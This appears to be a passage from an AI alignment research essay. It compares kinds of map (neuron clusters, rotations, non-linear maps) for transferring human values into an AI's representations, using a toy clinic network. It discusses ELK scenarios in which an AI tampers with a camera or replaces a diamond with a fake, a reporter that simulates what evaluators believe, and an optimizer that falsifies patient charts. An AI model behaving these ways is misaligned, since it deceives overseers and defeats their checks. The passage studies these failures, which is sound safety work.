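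A utility function also leaves out the reasons people value things. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. A utility function can record that she values both, but not that she values vaccination for the sake of avoiding flu. If the vaccine stopped working, a transferred utility function could keep rewarding vaccination. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) proposes a condition linking utility functions to causal graphs. This condition could help determine which parts of a utility function should stay the same in a new context. The reach of a value transfer therefore depends on how people represent their values as well as on the map.

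### Changing one neuron in the clinic

The clinic's rotation loses no information about W (recovery), so U_L = w ranks the four ordinary states exactly as the human does. If edits to w and r (the reading of R, the chart) count as interventions, the rotation also allows separate control of W and R.

Edits to single neurons are different. Adding an amount δ to h₁ adds δ/√2 to both w and r. The table shows what happens when someone sets h₁ to 0, as deleting the neuron would:

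| Patient and chart (W, R) | Neurons before | Neurons after | w after | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −0.71) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

This edit has the same result as setting W and R to 0 when the chart is correct, but when the chart is wrong, it gives both readings values that have no meaning in the human's model. No single intervention on the human's model matches all four rows, so a certificate based on the rotation does not cover this edit.

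Since U_H depends only on W, we could avoid the rotation by leaving R out of the human's model. Both neurons can then form a single cluster for W, and the original cluster condition holds if we consider only edits to the whole cluster. But every edit to W also overwrites R, so the clinic may bill the wrong people. Billing errors don't change U_L because they don't change U_H. Anyone who also cares about billing needs both variables in the model, and then the neurons no longer divide into separate clusters.

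### Recovery or the chart?

Suppose that the clerk has made no mistakes so far. In every recorded case h₂ is 0, and three different readings agree:

| Patient and chart (W, R) | w | r | h₁/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), not yet seen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0), not yet seen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Someone who fits a map to these records could therefore transfer value to the chart by accident, even with a linear map.

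The same ambiguity arises when an AI learns values from feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that a person scores an outcome by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person likes it. The feedback reflects the features the person believes are present. In one example, people watching a video thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Anyone who knew about this false belief could interpret their praise as praise for grasping.

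In Lang and Forré's model, the clinic evaluator's feedback can leave her weights on W and R undetermined. Suppose she sees only charts, trusts them, and gives a score of 1 to a patient whose chart says "recovered", believing that W and R are both 1. If her weights for W and R are a and b, the score implies only that a + b = 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all fit, and they correspond exactly to the readings w, r and h₁/√2. If she also examines a recovered patient whose chart is wrong and again gives a score of 1, then a must be 1. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about what she observes linearly span all the feature combinations that can occur.

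They also show when an AI's features can stand in for the human's. Suppose a matrix A translates the AI's features f into the human's, and v lists the human's weights. The utility of an outcome is then

v·(Af) = (Aᵀv)·f,

so the AI can use the weights Aᵀv on its own features. In the clinic, v = (1, 0) becomes (1/√2, 1/√2), a weight for each neuron. A doesn't have to be invertible, and the human's features don't need separate clusters. But this only evaluates outcomes. It provides coverage without prediction or separate control.

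Causal tests can do more. Suppose the network's outputs predict whether the patient goes home, which depends on W, and whether the clinic sends a bill, which depends on R. An experimenter takes an ill patient as the base and a recovered one as the source, both with correct charts, and copies one reading:

| Reading copied | Neurons afterwards | Goes home | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | (0.71, 0.71) | Yes | No |
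| r | (0.71, −0.71) | No | Yes |
| h₁/√2 | (1.41, 0) | Yes | Yes |

Under the human's model, changing recovery alone sends the patient home without a bill, so only w passes. The experimenter finds the right reading without seeing a wrong chart because the outputs distinguish W from R and the experimenter knows which output should respond to which variable.

With an unrestricted map, passing the same test does not protect any patient. Suppose the output layer depends only on whether w and r exceed 0.5. A non-linear map can make copying its "W" produce the activations (0.8, 0.6), for which the network predicts that the patient goes home without a bill. Copying in the other direction can produce (0.8, −0.6), which gives the opposite predictions. The map can still label (0.71, 0.71), the activations of a real recovered patient with a wrong chart, as "not recovered". It passes every swap between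 patients with correct charts but follows R when a chart is wrong. This is a small case of the triviality theorem by Sutter and colleagues.

### A reporter that translates and one that simulates

Choosing between recovery and the chart is a simple version of the eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a plan and predicts what a camera will show. The AI searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people, and some of these plans may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, but people watching the video cannot see it. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions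 such as whether the diamond is still there.

The reporter is meant to be a direct translator, which computes each variable in the human's model from the predictor's variables. It might become a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, and those are the only cases where people can provide reliable training answers. If people make mistakes in their answers, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. In the clinic, training by someone who sees only charts could produce a reporter that reads r.

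In causal abstraction terms, a direct translator is a state map τ. Christiano and colleagues say they have no precise way to specify its functions, or even to explain why those functions should exist. The commuting condition could supply part of the specification by requiring the translated state to change under interventions as the human's model predicts.

Their own example of a translator is a problem for the cluster condition. The predictor has a variable for each point in space, which records what is at that point. The translator checks every point to locate the diamond and would have to do the same to locate the robber, so the two clusters would overlap completely. A list of objects with their positions would separate the diamond from the robber, but converting the points to such a list is not a rotation. If this example is typical, both the cluster condition and a restriction to rotations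 would reject honest translators.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behavior cannot guarantee honesty. The theorem concerns robustly capable agents, which act optimally however the environment's probabilities change. A training strategy that does not favor one such agent over another may produce one that simulates the evaluator, even if all the feedback during training is correct. In the paper's model, agents and people share a list of named variables, so the problem exists even without a mismatch of concepts.

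The theorem rules out certainty from behavior alone, but methods that rely on behavior may still work in practice. For instance, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model which level applies, in the hope that it will later answer as if to an ideal evaluator. A guarantee would need other information, and a map of the AI's activations is one possible source.

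Such a map can also go wrong by reasoning for itself rather than simulating anyone. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* notes that a reporter may learn to do this, and that many such reporters fit all the training answers. A flexible map that computes recovery from stored symptoms would be one of them. Its answers might be right, but they would leave out anything the AI had worked out and the map had not.

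### Why simplicity may not favor the translator

Christiano and colleagues explain why a penalty on complexity could select the human simulator over the translator, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. The simulator's size depends only on the human's model, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor and so become the more complex reporter once the predictor is large enough. For example, if the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, even counting the people in a room may take a very long formula.

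They consider other penalties as well:

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favor the translator | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Long computations | The translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions | Reading a huge predictor may take longer than simulating a person |
| Relying on results that the predictor computes late | The theft happens before the end of the video | Tampering with the camera can settle what people will believe before it is clear whether a theft will happen |
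| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits one predictor, while a simulator needs only its video | A simulator can check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

They find the first of these penalties the most promising, because a carefully chosen dataset might make simulation slow enough that the penalty favors a translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another problem with proposals that use extra tasks about predicting people. A scrambled simulator could do badly on those tasks, so poor performance would not show that a model was a translator.

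In the clinic example, simplicity does not distinguish w from r, because they are equally simple. Restricting maps to rotations also limits their complexity, and it might even favor the wrong concept. An AI trained on human judgments could store its prediction of the evaluator's belief along a single direction and the truth in a more complicated form. A search limited to rotations would then find the predicted belief. This is conjecture, but none of the results on rotations rules it out.

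The right translation may also be long because an AI's concepts differ from ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers whether a faithful translation of human concepts would fit inside the AI at all. If it would not, no map could provide a meaningful transfer. He assigns a probability of roughly 10–20% to the view, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the concepts of advanced AI systems will be alien where it matters.

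Yudkowsky replied that he expects some overlap for concepts that help predict nature, such as electrons. He expects less for concepts tied to actions, and least for reflective concepts such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. He considers human values heavily reflective. One commenter objected that an AI would need to represent people's values to predict them well. If Yudkowsky is right, finding months or grammatical number inside a language model is weak evidence that researchers could find values there.

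### Two useless abstractions that pass

Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023) on abstractions of computations starts from a version of the commuting condition. A computation has a memory state and a rule for updating it. An abstraction discards part of the state, and it is consistent if the remaining part has its own update rule, so that updating and abstracting give the same result in either order.

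Two useless abstractions satisfy this condition, one that keeps the entire computation and one that merges all states into a single state. Jenner therefore also asks for an abstraction that is as small as possible while still predicting the aspects of the output that matter. According to a later note in the agenda, a unique smallest abstraction always exists under one definition of size. Jenner doubts this definition is right, because in practice it might often select the full computation.

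A sensible target would be the smallest consistent abstraction from which U_H can still be computed. Keeping the entire computation leaves U_H untranslated, while merging all states makes every outcome equally good. In the clinic, the smallest such abstraction keeps W and drops R, as long as the chart has no effect on recovery. If doctors stop treating patients whose charts are marked "recovered", the abstraction must keep R too, although nobody values R for its own sake. A transfer may therefore need to get some variables right even though they do not appear in the utility function.

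Jenner lists limitations that also affect value transfer. The framework matches each step of the computation with one abstract step, but "treat the patient" may correspond to thousands of steps in an AI's model. The framework also requires exact consistency, which real abstractions rarely achieve.

The agenda also offers a reason to care about ownership. Jenner asks why anyone should match a network's internal structure if a simple program with similar behavior would be just as useful. The proposed answer is the hypothesis that the most practical way to approximate a complicated computation on many inputs is to approximate its structure. If that is true, a map that reads the AI's own concept is more likely to work in new states than one that computes a substitute.

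### Four kinds of map compared

The next table applies the five guarantees to each kind of map. Its entries are inferences from the theorems and experiments on networks, assuming that each map fits as well as its kind allows.

| Guarantee | Neuron clusters | Rotated subspaces | Overlapping dictionaries | Unrestricted non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes, if τ handles every value of each cluster | Yes, with a rule for readings such as 0.5 | Yes, but outcomes with identical activations must share a utility | Yes, but utilities outside the fitted states are arbitrary |
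| Prediction | Yes, for edits to whole clusters | Yes, if edits that depend on the current state count | Only while the active concepts do not interfere | Yes, for swaps, but rival algorithms pass too |
| Separate control | Yes, because clusters share no neurons | Yes, for edits along a subspace, but not for edits to single neurons | Usually not, because changing one concept shifts others | Only in the new coordinates, where the map may do the separating |
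| Ownership | Not guaranteed, because an edit can break a cancellation between neurons | Not guaranteed, because a direction can mix an unused signal with an idle pathway | Not guaranteed, because an entry can detect a concept without controlling only that concept | No, because the map can compute the concept itself |
| Reach | Only if the match is exact for all states, or as far as tests support it | Same as for clusters, and tests must include new combinations of concepts | Only for combinations that do not interfere | No, because a perfect fit places no limit on new states |

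Even when a value transfer certifies prediction, it shows only that two models agree. Jørgensen and colleagues fix which real actions count as interventions, then construct a τ-abstraction that turns a model with correct predictions about interventions into one with incorrect predictions. An AI's high-level summary can therefore be inaccurate even if its world model is accurate.

Clusters and rotations differ mainly in separate control, and that difference depends on which edits someone needs to cover. Neither provides ownership by itself. Unrestricted maps do well in the upper rows only because they can meet those requirements without revealing anything about the AI.

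### The case for keeping clusters

A defender of clusters can argue that a false certificate is worse than a missing one, because people who wrongly believe that an AI's utility function tracks recovery may give it control of the clinic, while people with no certificate stay cautious. Restricting maps to clusters of neurons leaves less room to construct one that finds a concept the network doesn't have. Cluster maps also cover pruning and damage to whole clusters, which act on neurons directly.

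One objection to this standard is that it rejects the clinic's network, even though the network encodes W perfectly. A defender of the standard can reply that developers should build networks that meet it. Researchers can already train small networks so that chosen neurons carry chosen variables, at least on toy tasks. But nobody has shown that this training works for a concept as broad as recovery, or how much it would reduce performance.

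The diamond example is harder to answer. It concerns the AI's world model, where clusters may overlap because of how the world is described, even if every variable in that model has its own neurons. A defender of the cluster condition could apply it only to the link between activations and the AI's variables, and accept a different standard for the link between the AI's variables and the human's.

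### The case for allowing rotations

Supporters of rotations can point out that it doesn't matter whether the clinic stores W in one neuron or two. The rotated description contains the same information, predicts the same outputs and lets someone change recovery without changing the chart. A rotation also cannot carry out most algorithms by itself. For example, it cannot compare W with R, so if the result of that comparison appears in the rotated description, the network probably computed it.

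Opponents can reply that weak maps still produce false positives, such as the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2. Rotations also miss non-linear encodings, and no one has proved that the concepts people value are encoded linearly. A search over rotations could therefore fail on an AI that represents people's values well, leaving them without a certificate for it.

The argument for rotations also applies only to activations, which are numbers that a computer can mix freely. In the AI's world model, one variable might be a patient's temperature and another the name of a drug, and no obvious rotation mixes the two. Supporters would need some other restriction on the link to the human's model. Lang and Forré's linear translation is one candidate, but it assumes that values are sums over features.

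### The case for any map that passes tests

The third position is that the form of a map should not matter. People do not know how an advanced AI will represent the world, and the diamond example shows that even a simple honest translation can be non-linear. On this view, one should judge a map by whether it works on new items, fails on untrained networks and passes the other tests for distributed maps. Restricting the form in advance offers no safety if it excludes the right translation.

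This position depends on having good tests, and the most important cases are those that people cannot check. Christiano and colleagues consider one way to get true answers in such cases. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other observers and then labels what really happened. This defeats a reporter that only imitates an observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible using human concepts, because that reporter can work out any trick a person could plan. Such a reporter would still miss tampering based on physics that no human understands.

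Optimization makes the problem worse because an AI that maximizes U_L looks for the states where U_L is highest, even if τ is wrong there, while a test only samples states. In the clinic, a map that is right about 99% of patients could still make falsifying charts the best plan if the other 1% are the patients with false charts. The same map might be useful if it were only used to flag suspicious cases for a doctor, since its mistakes would not then determine what the AI tries to bring about.
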